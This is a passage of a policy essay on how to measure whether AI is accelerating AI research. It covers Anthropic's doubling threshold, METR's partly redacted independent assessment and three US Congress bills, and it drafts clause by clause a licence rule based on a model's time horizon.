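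The threshold had also changed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July version as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

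Twice as fast might sound like a doubling of researchers' productivity, and Anthropic had to clarify in April that it wasn't. Cotra shows how different the two are. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

(1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2

Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for less extreme assumptions and for ideas getting harder to find, and arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. A threshold of "twice as fast"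 would therefore have been crossed much earlier if it referred to researchers' productivity than if it referred to overall progress.

Anthropic's public position moved quickly once it had to apply the definition.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
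| 9 November | Technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company had met the threshold |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the November statements are compatible. The technical report judged one model, while the prospectus considered the company's overall pace and the models it expected to build. A rule that lets a company "expect" a crossing can give earlier warning than one that waits for a measurement, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because they would have to examine the forecast.

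The tests could not settle the matter. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its own assessment in the August report because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the previous report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey was small and asked coarse questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

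### What METR could publish

METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

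The main published evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

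These figures don't settle whether a literal threshold of 2 has been crossed. The calculation used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 37% chance that the true figure exceeds 2 if the distribution is centred on 1.9, and about 56% if it is centred on the middle of the interval. The result also depends on whether the rule counts all of the acceleration or only AI's share. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, which is easier to satisfy.

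METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it was not conclusive either.

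In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but regrets that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the redactions. He suggests that Congress obtain the full report. Keeping the public version redacted while giving Congress the full one is sensible, since competitors could misuse the details but a regulator needs them to judge the conclusion.

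The access did expose one gap between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August Risk Report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the Risk Report and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

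Anthropic chose the metric, interpreted the evidence and announced the result. METR could disagree in public, which is better than no outside check, but it could not decide that a crossing had occurred. Other companies set their own definitions. According to FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its two levels for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Without a common measurement, nobody can tell whether Google is further behind or has set higher thresholds.

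### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 the US Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. The news outlet Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in what would prompt the government to act.

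The SAFE AI Act is an outline. Its sponsors promise mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement names no metric, so officials would have to judge the danger themselves. That makes the emergency power closer to British discretion than to the German brake. Transformer reported that the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be 32 times as long by then.

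Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a company's plan to release one would set off the process. This is stricter than the EU's presumption, under which a company can release a model and contest its classification. The Act's effect would depend almost entirely on how it defines "advanced", and that definition could easily become a single-number threshold.

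The FRONTIER Act relies more on the size of the company. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after the release of the 269-page draft it came from. It would require the largest developers to publish risk frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Transformer noted that Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.

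FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the original draft with the laws of California and New York. Under the draft, a company counted as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the states use a revenue test only to define large developers. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, which avoided one of the faults that Gomez and colleagues found in SB 53.

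Revenue is easy to audit and spares small companies, but it measures the company, not the model. A start-up with $20 million in revenue could publish the weights of a very capable model and remain outside the draft's definition. A threshold based on a time horizon or an index score would cover that model, but it would introduce all the measurement problems that a revenue figure avoids.

### Rewriting a licence rule

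Suppose a legislator proposes requiring a licence for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. The rule looks precise, and it would apply at once because METR already reports horizons of about a work week for the best models.

The proposal doesn't specify what the licence permits or which test counts. METR's researchers got anything from five to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 from different analyses of the same runs. If the fear is automated AI research, the licence also has to cover internal use. The first clause might read:

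> A developer needs a licence to release a model, or to use it for AI research, if the model's 50% time horizon exceeds 40 hours on version 1 of the agency's test, measured at the highest effort setting the developer uses for its own work.

Version 1 will saturate. Before switching to version 2, the agency should run several older models on both. If their horizons are on average 1.25 times as long on the new version, the 40-hour threshold has to rise to 50 hours to mark the same level of capability.

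The rule also needs someone other than the developer to take the measurement. METR's usual process takes at least one to two weeks, so allowing a month is realistic. The dispute over redactions also suggests deciding in advance who can see which information.

> The agency appoints and pays an evaluator, which reports within 30 days of getting full access. The agency sees the whole report and publishes the reading, its interval and a list of what it has withheld.

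The proposal treats a reading of 39 hours as safe and one of 41 as dangerous, although no current test can tell them apart. The agency could instead act on the probability that the threshold has been crossed. A government that considers a missed crossing twice as bad as a false alarm would act when that probability exceeds one third.

> A model needs a licence if the evaluator finds at least a one-in-three chance that its horizon exceeds 40 hours.

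Suppose the test's error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. If its 95% interval extends a factor of two in each direction, a reading of about 34 hours triggers this clause. If the interval extends a factor of five in each direction, a reading of about 28 hours is enough. Because a less precise test triggers the clause at a lower reading, the developer has a reason to help the evaluator improve the test. The agency has no such reason, so it should have to publish its method before seeing a model.

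Some models will have no usable reading. The developer may refuse access, the evaluator may fall behind, or the model may be too strong for the test. If the longest tasks take 30 hours and a model passes most of them, the test can't show that the model's horizon is under 40 hours.

> If the developer withholds access, or the model passes more than half of the longest tasks on a test whose tasks are all shorter than 40 hours, the model needs a licence. If the evaluator is late for any other reason, the developer may continue internal testing but may not release the model or use it for AI research for another 30 days.

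The rule also needs a second measure. If the fear is automated research, this measure could be a randomised trial like METR's pilot with Fable 5. Trials are slow, so the agency could reserve them for doubtful cases. The figure of 1.5 below is only an illustration, and someone would have to justify it.

> If the chance of a crossing is between 10% and one third, the agency runs a trial on several research tasks. The model needs a licence if it speeds up those tasks by at least 1.5 times compared with the best licensed model. The agency may order the same trial for a model with a lower reading if it publishes its reasons.

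With the more precise test, readings between about 25 and 34 hours would lead to a trial. The last sentence serves the same purpose as the EU's designation power, because it covers a model that scores badly on the time horizon but is unusually good at research.

Developers need a way to correct mistakes, and Lombardy's case shows that a right to object is not enough if nobody examines the records. The appeal panel should therefore see the individual test runs.

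> The developer may appeal within 14 days on the ground that the measurement is wrong. A panel with access to every test run decides within 30 days, and the licence requirement stays in force until it does. A second appeal requires new evidence.

Finally, the threshold should expire, because both the frontier and the danger at a given horizon will change. But if the whole rule lapsed, companies could get rid of it by delaying the renewal.

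> The figures in this rule expire after six months unless the agency renews them with published evidence. If they expire, every new model from a developer that already holds a licence needs a review before release.

One objection to these safeguards is that they make a 13-word rule long and complicated. Testing, the time to appeal and the panel's decision can take 74 days, during which the frontier's horizon would grow by about 60%. A trial would add weeks. Every new term also gives a company's lawyers something to dispute, including what "full access" means and which tasks count as research. A large developer can afford these disputes more easily than a new agency can.

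The objection is strongest against the trial and the appeal, which take the most time. Naming the test version and deciding what a missing reading means take almost none once the rule is in force. Under the short rule, officials would still have to answer those questions, but only after the first crossing, when the developer already knew which answer would free its model. Keeping the licence requirement in force during an appeal removes much of the incentive to delay, but it also makes a false alarm more expensive, particularly for a small company with only one model to sell. If the agency had to give up one safeguard for speed, it could drop the trial and require a licence at a 10% chance of a crossing, though it would then stop more harmless models.
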